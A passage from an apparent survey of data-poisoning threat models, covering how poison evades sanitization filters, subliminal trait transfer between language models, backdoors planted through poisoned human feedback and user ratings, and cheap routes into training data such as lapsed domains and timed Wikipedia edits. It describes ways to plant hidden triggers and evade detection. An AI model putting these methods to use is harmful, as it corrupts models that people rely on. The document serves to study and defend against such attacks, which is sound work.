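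Strong contamination was treated as the harder problem partly because the attacker sees the sample, but that advantage nearly disappears if the learner collects enough extra data and selects from it at random. Blanc and Valiant conclude that hiding a dataset gives little extra protection. But both of their attackers can tailor their strategy to the true distribution and the learning algorithm, so the result does not show whether hiding those would help. It also assumes that the clean examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that the attacker acts once, so it does not cover an attacker who watches a model change from week to week.

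### How many turns modern models give an attacker

Pre-training a language model is close to the one-shot case. The developer gathers text, trains for a long time and doesn't let outsiders test the unfinished model. An attacker who plants web pages, or times an edit to an existing one, must choose the poison before seeing any result. The poison must also survive later training, such as training on the corrective examples that weakened Souly and colleagues' backdoors.

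When developers crawl the web repeatedly, an attacker can try more than once, though the attempts would probably be months apart. After a model's release, the attacker can check whether their trigger works, then change their pages before the developer collects text for the next model. Pages from the first attempt may still be online and add to the poisoned text in the second.

Tuning a model on users' ratings is more like the weekly filter, because the people who give the ratings can also see how the model answers. If the mail provider updated its assistant every month from such ratings, a spammer could ask it about pharmacies, rate the answers, wait for the update and ask again. The same is true when a developer keeps fine-tuning on users' conversations.

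Poison may also have more influence at this stage. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured the gradients of poisoned and clean examples while a model learned to recognise clothes. The poisoned gradients were larger, and the gap was widest when they retrained a finished network, because it had already learned the clean examples and their gradients were now small. The model they trained from scratch for comparison was a simpler linear one, so the stage of training may not explain the whole difference.

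Frequent updates also give the developer more chances to catch the attack. The developer can compare each new version of the assistant with the version from before the first round of ratings, which would reveal a slow drift that a month-to-month comparison misses. This works only if the test questions happen to cover the subject the attacker chose.

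## Stealth as a limit on the attacker

Anyone who reads a pharmacy advertisement marked "not spam" can see that the label is wrong. The 500 accounts behind such reports might also look odd, especially if the spammer opened them all in one week. But if nobody reads the reports or looks up the accounts, and the retrained filter does as well as usual on its test mail, the attack stays hidden. Stealth therefore depends on who is looking, and at what:

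| Observer | What they examine | The attack is stealthy if | In the weekly filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Single training examples | Each one looks genuine and correctly labelled | Staff who label mail |
| Automatic filter | Each example's features, compared with the rest | No example is an outlier | Software that drops odd messages before training |
| Developer | Accuracy on held-out data | Accuracy stays in its usual range | An engineer who compares this week's filter with last week's |
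| Auditor | Where the data came from, and when | The sources look ordinary and unconnected | An investigator who looks up the reporting accounts |
| User | The finished model's answers | The answers seem normal | A customer who misses an email |

### Stealth in the two-level problem

An automatic filter accepts some examples and discards the rest. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, call the accepted ones the feasible set, F. The victim trains only on examples inside F, so the attacker's problem becomes:

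maximise A(θ*) over D_p ⊆ F, with at most m examples,

where θ* = argmin_θ L((D ∪ D_p) ∩ F, θ)

If the feasible set F is fixed, the attacker gains nothing from examples outside it, because the filter would remove them. A human reader also has a feasible set, the examples they would accept, but nobody can define it precisely. The limit ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε on changes to an image is a rough substitute for it.

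The developer's check restricts the trained model instead of the data:

accuracy of θ* on H ≥ a − τ

where H is the held-out data, a is the accuracy the developer expects and τ is the drop they will tolerate. An auditor's check might restrict each source, for example to ten reports per account. The attacker only has to satisfy the checks that someone actually carries out.

Steinhardt and colleagues studied two simple filters. Let μ_y be the average of the examples with label y, and μ_−y the average of the other class. The sphere filter keeps an example if it lies close enough to its own class's average:

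‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

The slab filter measures the distance only along the line that joins the two averages:

|(x − μ_y) · (μ_y − μ_−y)| ≤ s_y

They gave the filters the true averages, which no real defender has, and trained a support vector machine on the remaining data. On two image tasks, telling 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, the error never exceeded 4%, even when the attacker added poison equal to 30% of the clean data. On film reviews, poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%. Reviews have thousands of word features, most of them irrelevant to whether the critic liked the film, and an attacker can use these to do damage while staying inside F.

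A real filter has to estimate the averages from data that may already contain poison, so the attacker can move F itself. With 30% poison, the error on the digits then rose to 40%, but the defence still held at 5% or less. The doubling rule had the same weakness because it compared each week's mail with the previous week's, which let the spammer beat it by gradual drift.

### Poison designed to pass the filter

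Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked five filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Two were the sphere and slab filters. The other three removed, respectively, examples that a first model fitted badly, examples far from their nearest neighbours, and examples that did not fit the main patterns found in the data by singular-value decomposition.

Their attacks included the filters as constraints in the optimisation, as in the formula above, and placed the poisoned examples close together. Each poisoned example then has near neighbours, so the nearest-neighbour filter does not flag it. A tight cluster can also become one of the main patterns in the data.

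The two-level problem was too expensive to solve exactly, so Koh and colleagues approximated it in three ways:

- The influence attack estimates how a small change to each poisoned example would shift the trained model, and makes the changes that do the most harm.
- The KKT attack picks a bad model first, then looks for poison that would make training settle on that model. The name comes from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which describe the solution of an optimisation problem.
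- The min-max attack repeatedly finds the acceptable example that the current model fits worst, adds it and updates the model.

Attacks designed to evade the filters, using poison equal to 3% of the clean data, raised the error on the Enron spam dataset from 3% to 24% and on film reviews from 12% to 29%. Older attacks not designed to evade them failed. The error on the digits dataset again hardly changed.

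The Enron result is the closest published parallel to the weekly filter, but it overstates what the spammer could do. For a training set of 100,000 messages, 3% is about 3,000 messages, six times what 500 accounts can supply, and the Enron attacker knew far more about the victim than a spammer would. The attack would also be noticed quickly, because a filter that misclassifies a quarter of its mail fails any accuracy check, but the engineer who sees the failure still won't know which messages to delete.

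Subtler attacks can evade filters without any such optimisation. *Witches' Brew* (2020) tested an outlier filter against its own targeted attack on small photographs. Discarding the 500 most suspicious images removed 248 poisoned ones, while discarding 500 at random would have removed 200. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters, including a language model acting as judge, on 100 poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 ordinary ones. Each filter flagged the most suspicious 2%, and most versions caught none of the poison, which consisted of ordinary-looking questions and answers on the right subject. Cinà and colleagues explain that filtering works because poison tends to lie outside the normal range of the data, but that is much less true of these examples than of crude poison.

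Some filters compare new data with a small set that the defender believes to be clean. In experiments reported in *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), one such detector caught 99.95% of poisoned images when all 100 of its reference images were clean, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an excellent filter has trouble with rare poison. Suppose a developer screens a million documents, of which 100 are poisoned, with a filter that catches 99% of poison and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents:

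- It flags 99 of the 100 poisoned documents.
- It flags 1% of the 999,900 clean documents, which is 9,999.
- Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, or 0.98%.

Reviewing the alarms at one minute each would take a person about 168 hours. The reviewer also could not detect the poisoning from the number of alarms, because the same filter would raise 10,000 alarms on a million clean documents.

If 10,000 of the million documents were poisoned, the filter would catch 9,900 of them and wrongly flag 9,900 clean ones, so half the alarms would be real. An attack that works with fewer examples is harder to find with the same filter, because a smaller share of the alarms is real. Fendley and colleagues therefore count "poison efficiency" as one dimension of stealth, alongside correct labels and natural-looking inputs and models.

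A developer who doesn't need to know which alarms are real can delete all 10,098 flagged documents. This removes 1% of the data and leaves one poisoned document, which is a good trade for someone training on web text. It is a worse trade for the mail provider, because an outlier filter tends to discard whatever is rare, and that might include most of the legitimate mail in Portuguese. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a cleaning method that starts from a few expert-verified examples, reports that filters without such a starting point tend to discard large volumes of clean data. The calculation also assumes that the filter catches 99% of the poison. If it caught only half, the attacker could make up the loss by submitting twice as much.

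### Does poison have to look innocent?

Much research on image poisoning assumes that poisoned examples must get past human inspection. Designers of clean-label attacks accept severe constraints so that a person who looks at a poisoned example will see nothing wrong. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues still listed getting past manual inspection among the main advantages of such methods. Huang and colleagues motivated MetaPoison in the same way, but they also imagined an attacker who leaves the altered pictures on the web for a scraping bot to collect. These two assumptions are hard to reconcile, because a bot does not inspect the pictures and often no person does either.

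Carlini and Terzis could use conspicuous poison because models that match images with captions learn from scraped pairs that no human has reviewed. Scraped data is appealing largely because it avoids the cost of review. Labelling ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost an estimated several million dollars. Their captions plainly did not fit the pictures, and their backdoor used a visible checkerboard patch. With only three mismatched pairs, the model gave a chosen photograph the attacker's label, out of 1,000 possible labels, 40% of the time. The backdoor, which used 300 images, worked about half the time. The only obstacle was software that deletes duplicates, and adding faint noise to the image or a few irrelevant words to the caption was enough to get past it.

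People read some training data. *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, a tutorial for clinicians, advises removing any sample with harmful content from medical fine-tuning data, though this advice is weak evidence of what medical developers do. A medical model may also have learned from text that no clinician saw. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of work by Alber and colleagues, reports that a small amount of false medical information planted in a popular language-model training set could produce a harmful model.

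Human inspection also catches some kinds of poison much better than others. When Zeng and colleagues had people inspect small photographs, they were good at spotting examples with altered labels and far better at it than existing software, though they still missed many. When the attacker had kept the labels correct and only slightly changed the pixels, people did little better than chance and worse than most of the software.

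For the weekly filter, how much stealth limits the spammer depends on which part of the training set is poisoned. Staff are responsible for 80,000 messages and see much of that mail, so poison there has to look right. If nobody reads the 20,000 user reports, the spammer can submit false labels there without disguising them.

Poison that looks normal to a person may still be detectable by software. Koh and colleagues point out that clean-label examples can fool people and still be outliers. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that backdoor attacks with invisible triggers can be more conspicuous inside the network than attacks with visible ones, perhaps because a trigger that changes few pixels has to produce a stronger internal signal to work.

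In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured the stealth of ten backdoor attacks on image classifiers by looking for traces in the image, in the network's internal representation of it, and in the network's parameters. No family of attacks was stealthy in all three places. Warping or coarsening an image left little for the eye to see but often left clear traces in the parameters. Clean-label attacks did the reverse. Some attacks also used a fainter trigger in training than at test time, so researchers reporting on stealth should specify which images they measured. Tajalli and colleagues argue that getting past one defence is poor evidence of stealth, because another defence may examine a different place.

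### A trait with no visible trace

Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from text that never mentions it, is the extreme case of poison that a reader would not notice. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, using a teacher that loved cats. Before fine-tuning the student, they deleted every teacher answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, so a reviewer who checked every line of the training data would find only numbers.

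Zur and colleagues proposed a possible explanation for why the teacher and student had to share a base model, the pre-trained model both were built from. They suggested that a model's tokens are entangled, so that making "cat" more likely also makes certain unrelated numbers more likely. A student built from the same base would share those accidental links. Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to the few positions where the teacher's prediction differs from the student's, and the effect vanished when training skipped those positions.

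The later paper *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that transmission also depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it freezes the model's weights and trains a small matrix to add to them. Transmission was strongest at an intermediate matrix size and disappeared under full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. It also depended on the wording of the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. A student fine-tuned to prefer wolves under a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under the same prompt, and in 0.9% under one that called it Qwen. An attacker would therefore have to guess the victim's base model, fine-tuning method and prompt.

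However, the effect is not limited to number sequences. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight new fine-tuning tasks, including summarising, but it was uneven. Summaries passed on a liking for whales almost every time but never a liking for giraffes. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student trained on number sequences to interpret an image generator's text prompts, and the generator then drew the teacher's favourite animal more often.

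Phantom Transfer is the more serious threat because it relaxed the shared-base condition and used ordinary requests and answers. Draganov and colleagues tested it against filters that catch cruder attacks. A search for unusual word frequencies found every example containing one well-known trigger word. On the Phantom Transfer data, it flagged 4–5% of the poisoned answers and 3.6% of the clean ones, so a flag was almost no evidence of poisoning.

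Draganov and colleagues then gave the defender unrealistic help by telling a language model the attack's method and subject, but it never flagged more than 5.8% of the poisoned answers. After this filtering, GPT-4.1 still named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 64% of answers, down from 80%. Having another model paraphrase every answer lowered the figure to 60% for Reagan, and from 33% to 8% for Stalin. The poisoned answers looked harmless to the researchers, but they did not test human reviewers.

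The trait is easier to find after training. When Draganov and colleagues asked the models directly about their favourite things, a judge noticed something odd in every test of the ordinary attack, compared with 30% for a clean model. The questions worked much less well when the preference depended on a trigger. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that the gradients from data carrying a trait correlate with the internal direction that gives the teacher that trait, so an auditor might spot the signal by computing how the data would change a model. Amjith and colleagues identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights alone, including traits that never showed up in its images.

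An auditor may still name the wrong trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher model can pass on traits similar to its own, sometimes more strongly than the original trait, so a student model's visible preference may differ from its teacher's.

### Goals that give the attack away

An availability attack conflicts with the developer's check by definition, because its objective is the loss of accuracy that the check measures. An attacker who must stay within the tolerance τ can do at most τ of damage overall, but can concentrate it. If the target group makes up a share s of the test data, then

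fall in accuracy = s × target damage + (1 − s) × collateral damage

Legitimate mail in Portuguese makes up 400 of every 100,000 messages, so its share, s, is 0.4%. A filter that misclassified all of it would lose only 0.4 points of accuracy. If the attack also raised the error on other mail by 1.3 points, accuracy would fall by 1.7 points in total, and most of the drop the engineer noticed would come from mail the attacker was not targeting. To hide a subpopulation attack, the attacker therefore mainly needs to limit errors outside the subpopulation.

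Backdoors rarely lower a model's accuracy on clean inputs by much. In Tajalli and colleagues' tests on a standard set of small photographs, clean accuracy was 94.7% without an attack and between 93.4% and 95.0% with one. Similarly, in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, GPT-4o scored about as well on standard medical tests after fine-tuning on poisoned data as after clean fine-tuning. But on a harder image dataset that Tajalli and colleagues tested, an attack that warps images lowered clean accuracy from 73.3% to 66.8%.

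The accuracy check also needs test data that the attacker has not influenced. If the provider sets aside some of the week's user reports as its test set, the set will include some of the spammer's false labels, and a filter that has learned to pass pharmacy advertisements will score better on those falsely labeled reports than one that blocks them.

Hiding from one observer can weaken an attack. Tajalli and colleagues tested an attack that places a visible patch on images and mixes in correctly labelled examples to keep the poison from forming a separate cluster inside the network. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded on 20–67% of triggered images, depending on the dataset, while the simple *BadNets* patch succeeded on nearly all of them.

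Making poisoned data look innocent does not help an attacker against an auditor who ignores its content. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) recommends integrity checks, which reject any file that has changed since the dataset's curators listed it, even if the new version looks harmless. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* uses the dates of the data to measure how long before training an attack began and how long it lasted. To pass an audit based on dates, a spammer has to open accounts early and use them normally for months, which takes more effort than making 500 reports look genuine.

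Some attackers don't need to hide for long. A spammer who poisons a spam filter so that the provider will switch it off succeeds when the engineers notice the damage, provided they can't repair it quickly. If they can restore last week's filter within an hour, the attack achieves very little.

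## Who can reach the training data

Hundreds of papers on data poisoning assume that the attacker can change the training set. Cinà and colleagues' overview of published attacks has columns for goal, knowledge, capability and strategy, but none for who the attacker is. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked how an attacker would get poisoned data into a real dataset.

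An attacker's access to training data depends on their position in the pipeline between the data source and the finished model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* makes the main distinction for language models: anyone on the web can reach pre-training data, while poisoning a later stage requires access that ordinary web users lack. This is mostly right, but chatbot users can reach a later stage by rating answers.

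### Publishing on the web

Anyone can publish a page or upload code to a public repository. The author controls both the features and labels of that content but can only insert data. They can't control whether a crawler collects it or whether the developer's filters keep it.

An attacker can get text into training data by commenting on other people's web pages. In a study by Graf and colleagues, about 85% of the pages with comments ran on WordPress, and the researchers could post without logging in on test copies with default settings. They posted nothing on live sites. Software can post comments in bulk. If someone tried to comment on every page in Common Crawl, a public web archive that feeds many training sets, 0.13% of the attempts would reach a training set. That percentage is about twice Wikipedia's share of one recent open corpus.

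This attacker usually knows little about the victim. Developers of open models are more exposed because they publish their data sources and filtering software, so an attacker can check in advance what would pass the filters. Graf and colleagues also worry about languages with little text online, where the same number of comments makes up a larger share of the training data.

Advertisements, like comments, place a stranger's text on other people's pages, but they don't get into Common Crawl, which stores a page before its advertisements load. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf's tests, this removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. Website owners could catch more attacks by moderating comments, and developers could strip comments out or compare each page with an earlier copy.

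### Buying a lapsed domain

Many image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, because storing the pictures would be expensive or raise privacy and copyright problems. Each developer therefore has to download the pictures again. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, someone else can buy it and replace the pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the developer receives a different picture from the one the curators saw.

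The buyer can therefore modify existing examples without breaking into anything, but can't change the captions or add addresses to the list. The buyer needs to know only what is on the list, which is public. In 2023, $60 spent this way would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, about 40,000, or the same share of the larger COYO-700M.

Carlini and colleagues tested such an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose captions whose pictures were hosted on domains that an attacker could buy for $1,000 in total, replaced 1,000 pictures and trained a model. The model gave a chosen photograph the attacker's label 60% of the time. They also bought a few lapsed domains from each of ten datasets, served no pictures and counted requests. Over six months they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

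A search of two datasets found no sign that anyone had used the attack. The only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

Integrity checks catch split-view poisoning by comparing each file with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of its original contents. The maintainers of six datasets began publishing hashes after the researchers warned them. But the check discards a lot of data. Of 3.3 million pictures in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprint. Most of the mismatched pictures had probably just been resized or saved in another format.

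### Editing a public wiki

Carlini and colleagues describe frontrunning poisoning, in which an attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before it is copied into a snapshot that developers train on. Wikipedia publishes these snapshots twice a month, and an edit that is live when the article is copied stays in that snapshot even if volunteers later undo it. Volunteers undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the attacker has to time the edit closely. The snapshot software copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a given page, usually to within half an hour.

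"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates from 18 months of editing records that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles by editing them just before they were copied into a snapshot. Across the other languages studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. The researchers made no edits, and they expect bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures. Wikipedia could make the attack harder by copying articles in random order, or by holding each snapshot for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime.

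How much influence an attacker gains by editing Wikipedia depends on the model. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 0.067% of the documents in the recent corpus that Graf and colleagues examined.

### Hosting a dataset that others use

Someone who compiles and distributes a dataset can change anything in it and give different copies to different people. Carlini and colleagues assume honest maintainers and note that the defences they propose fail if a maintainer is compromised.

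The host's main difficulty is persuading developers to use the data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a supplier who exploits developers' preference for data that raises their scores on standard benchmarks. In one experiment, 10% of the preference pairs trained a model to express a negative view of AI when prompted on certain AI topics, yet the poisoned data still improved the model's benchmark score. The models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned pairs but wrote such answers only some of the time on new prompts. A developer who looks only at the benchmark would see a reason to adopt the dataset, so catching this attacker requires tests on other subjects.

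### Labelling data for pay

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a dishonest worker who helps train a chatbot to be harmless. The worker writes a prompt, compares two of the model's answers and marks the less harmful one. The worker therefore controls the prompts and labels but not the text of the answers.

Rando and Tramèr simulated an attacker who wanted a secret word that would make the finished chatbot comply with any harmful request. They took a public set of about 42,500 comparisons between answers, added the word to some of the prompts, and swapped the preferred answer in those examples. The poisoning had to affect first the reward model and then the chatbot.

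The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) cut its accuracy at picking the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger word was present. Without the word, its accuracy hardly changed, even when 10% of the comparisons were poisoned. The chatbot was much more resistant. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters acquired the full backdoor only when about 5% of the comparisons, or some 2,100, were poisoned. A rate of 3% was enough when the developer trained for longer or the attacker kept to one harmful topic.

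Rando and Tramèr say that poisoning 5% of the data may be impractical for a real attacker. Whether it is depends on how the developer divides the labeling. If 20 people hand-label 40,000 of the weekly filter's messages, each supplies 2% of the training set, four times as much as the spammer with 500 accounts.

Reviewers can't catch this attacker by searching for harmful prompts, because workers are supposed to write them. If one person wrote the prompt and another compared the answers, no single worker would control both. Rando and Tramèr mention this precaution, but the developers whose procedure they copied had not tried it, because a single worker per prompt gave good results. The experiment also assumes that nobody checks the labels and that the developer reuses the workers' prompts to train the chatbot.

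### Rating a chatbot's answers

Users who press "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" have even less control, since they can't write the answers they rate. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and approves the answer when the model picks the false one.

In an experiment with simulated ratings, a model with 7 billion parameters was trained on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned. It then chose a false statement about an invented animal in 51% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, 100 poisoned ratings among about 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate from 34% to 73%. The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share.

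Multiple-choice tests overstate how well this attack works. When the researchers asked open questions, the invented facts and false news didn't appear at ordinary poisoning levels. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, they appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure programming was easier to teach. With 200 poisoned ratings, the model wrote a known security flaw into 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suspect that it is easier to strengthen something the model already tends to do than to override what it has learned.

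The study couldn't test the safeguards of commercial services. A provider could limit how many ratings it counts from each account, as a mail provider does with spam reports. If a provider also trains on conversations, users write their own side of each one and can influence the model's side only through what they ask.

### Positions with full control

A **customer of a fine-tuning service** uploads the whole fine-tuning set and so controls every feature and label. The attack can be very cheap, as with the ten examples that made GPT-4o write endless answers for less than a dollar. But the provider normally trains a separate copy for each customer, so other people are exposed to the poisoned model only if the customer publishes it or builds a product on it. The provider can screen the uploaded data and test the result, while the eventual users may not know the model was fine-tuned.

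**An employee or intruder** can insert, modify and delete data after the filters have run. They may also know the learning algorithm, the defences and the rest of the training set. They need a job at the developer or a way to break in, and they risk prosecution. Colleagues might notice unexplained changes if the developer logs access and keeps fingerprints of its stored data, though an administrator may be able to alter the logs too.

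**The supplier of a pre-trained model** chose all its training data and can also edit its parameters. A developer who downloads the model usually can't inspect that data and has to check the trained model instead. Vasilios Mavroudis, a co-author of the 250-document study, told Fortune (2025) that companies should treat data the way manufacturers treat supply chains, by checking sources more closely and testing more after training. A supplier's backdoor would have to survive the developer's further training, which the supplier can't foresee.

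### Money, competition and state influence

Criminals are likely to prefer cheap ways to reach training data that don't expose them. They already buy lapsed domains to spread malware and steal data, so poisoning a dataset this way would need no new skills. The false news in Hillel's experiments included a sudden fall in the stock market, which someone could profit from, and the insecure code could leave programs open to later theft.

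Companies could gain by making models recommend them. Graf and colleagues tested poison that favoured one carmaker, aircraft manufacturer or vaccine over a rival. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) poisoned preference data to change how a model spoke about chosen entities, and found that positive opinions were generally easier to plant than negative ones. A firm may therefore find it easier to promote itself than to damage a competitor. Many firms already write web pages in the hope that chatbots will repeat them. This meets the definition of data poisoning if the aim is to influence later training, even when every statement is true.

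The best evidence of state influence concerns Russia. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, examined the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes propaganda in bulk. DFRLab thinks the network is almost certainly intended to shape what language models say. Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

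A page can be archived without a model learning it. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the opening sentences of known articles to complete. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from a site in another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Pravda couldn't be tested this way because most of its articles are newer than the model. Completing an article from its first sentence shows only that the model memorised the text. Finding out whether ordinary users get more pro-Russian answers as a result would take a separate test.

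### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly because they object to AI or to companies using their work without permission. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project launched in January 2026 that asks website owners to feed crawlers an endless supply of faulty data, including code with logic errors. The project's statement cites the danger that machine intelligence poses to humanity and includes the line "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous source told *The Register* that the members work for major US AI companies. If so, they chose a method open to outsiders, although some of them might have been able to poison data more effectively from inside their companies.

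Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, measured what Poison Fountain produces. They collected 2,000 responses in August 2026 and had three people read a sample of 322. About 68% of these contained at least one fault, such as a false fact or broken logic. A standard set of filters for code datasets accepted 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, because the filters check a program's form but not whether it is correct.

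In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl, a public web archive, stored only 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own feed and none from the one independent site that Zhang and colleagues checked. It stored 495 from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages, and one Nepenthes page had reached FineWeb, a published pre-training dataset. Commercial developers run their own crawlers and don't publish what they collect, so they may have stored more of these documents.

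None of this is evidence that Poison Fountain has affected a trained model, and there are reasons to doubt that it has. Its faulty documents share no trigger and are meant to cause general damage, which usually requires poisoning a large share of the data. Fourteen documents are a tiny share of an archive that adds roughly 2 billion pages a month.

Nightshade, a tool artists use to alter their pictures before posting them, has better evidence behind it. Its developers used fewer than 100 poisoned images to corrupt how the image generator Stable Diffusion XL responds to a prompt. Later researchers found that protections of this kind weaken when the trainer adapts to them or simply enlarges the pictures. The laboratory result doesn't establish that pictures posted by artists have damaged a commercial model.

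Protesters who appear to have poisoned an AI system may only have influenced its web search results. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), members of a Reddit group with 46,000 followers posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and DuckDuckGo's AI search summary temporarily repeated the claim. The summary probably found the posts through a web search, in which case no model had learned anything from them. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the posts were clearly satire.

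### The positions compared

The spammer with 500 accounts resembles Hillel's user, but has one advantage: they write the messages that they label.

| Position | Control over the data | How much | Knowledge | Cost | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of web pages, code or comments | Inserts content with its labels | Many attempts, few of which survive | Little, unless the developer publishes its sources and filters | Hosting or automated posting | Website moderators, the developer's filters |
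| Buyer of lapsed domains | Replaces pictures but not captions | 0.01% of a large image dataset | The public list of addresses | About $60 | A developer who checks fingerprints |
| Wiki editor | Changes text shortly before a snapshot | An estimated 6.5% of English Wikipedia, before bans and limits | The snapshot schedule | Time and accounts | Volunteers, if the snapshot waits for them |
| Host of a shared dataset | Everything in the dataset | Up to all of it | The dataset and the public benchmarks | Building data that developers want | A developer who tests beyond the benchmark |
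| Hired labeller | Labels and sometimes prompts | Their share of the work, perhaps 2% | The labelling instructions | None, since the job is paid | A second labeller |
| User who rates answers | Prompts and ratings but not answers | Hundreds of ratings | Answers from the current model | Time and accounts | A provider who limits ratings per account |
| Fine-tuning customer | All features and labels | The whole fine-tuning set, for one copy of the model | Answers from the model, rarely its parameters | From less than a dollar | The provider, or testers of the published model |
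| Employee or intruder | Inserts, modifies and deletes | Any amount their access allows | Potentially everything, including defences | A job or a break-in, and legal risk | Colleagues, access logs |
| Supplier of a pre-trained model | All the original data, and the parameters | Any amount | Everything except the victim's later training | Building a model that others want | A developer who tests the model before and after further training |

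## Which combinations of goal, access and knowledge are realistic

An attacker's position in the pipeline rules out some goals and makes others pointless. A company that trains the spam filter for the mail provider could put anything into the model, but if it ruined the filter, the provider would notice during testing and refuse to pay. A threat model can therefore clearly specify an attacker's goal, budget and knowledge and still describe an attacker who is unlikely to exist.

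### Four rules and their exceptions

An outside trainer cannot simply ruin a model's accuracy, because the customer can test the model before accepting it. Cinà and colleagues consider availability attacks infeasible when an untrusted company trains the model, and they found that researchers had studied these attacks only where the victim does the training.

This rule covers only the damage that the customer measures. A sponge-poisoned model passes an accuracy test but wastes energy. A filter that blocks all legitimate mail in Portuguese would probably pass too, since that mail is 0.4% of the total. A customer who outsources training because they lack data may also have no labelled mail to test with, or may use test data the trainer supplied.

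Testing also limits attackers who can only insert data. If the provider keeps last week's filter whenever the new one does worse, an availability attack through user reports achieves little. The provider can't do this for long, though, because an old filter gets worse as spam changes.

A backdoor with an input trigger is useless unless someone supplies the trigger at test time. A spammer can easily do this because they write both the poisoned messages and the later advertisements. An attacker who poisons a model that reads a hospital's own X-rays would probably need an accomplice in the hospital to insert the trigger.

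Attackers don't have to deliver some triggers themselves. Users may type the trigger if it is a politician's name, and the backdoors in *SilentCall* and *MetaBackdoor* reacted to the date and to the length of the input. Cinà and colleagues describe a face-recognition attack that used a smile as the trigger. But the attacker has less control over when such a backdoor fires, so it may fire in front of someone who investigates. Physical triggers are also less certain to work, since few studies have tested them under different lighting or camera angles.

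A targeted attacker needs to know the input in advance, because they design the poison around it and don't alter the input later. Cinà and colleagues point out that Shafahi's feature-collision attack and *Witches' Brew* were each tested on the same images used to design them. They doubt such attacks would work on camera photographs, because every picture of the same object differs.

The attacker may know the input exactly if it is a fixed file, such as a company's logo or a published press release. Sometimes a partial guess is enough, as when Nelson and colleagues guessed 30% of the words in an email. An attacker can also design the poison using inputs that resemble the target and hope that it generalises. Muñoz-González and colleagues did this, but Cinà and colleagues think the method needs too much computation for large networks. Subpopulation attacks are faster, but they work much better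 on some groups than on others.

A spammer knows the exact wording of their own advertisement, but can also reword it at test time, which usually takes less effort than poisoning. Targeted poisoning therefore makes most sense when someone else writes the message and the attacker can predict it, as with a competitor's bid.

A broad attack needs a large share of the data because the model still learns the right answers from the clean examples. Cinà and colleagues cite two attacks that damaged deep networks by controlling almost the entire training set, and they call this success not very surprising. The exceptions are mostly simple models such as SpamBayes, which was ruined when dictionary emails made up 1% of the messages. A large share is easier to reach when the dataset is small. One contributor could write 10% of a 1,000-example fine-tuning set in a few days.

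### How much access outsiders have

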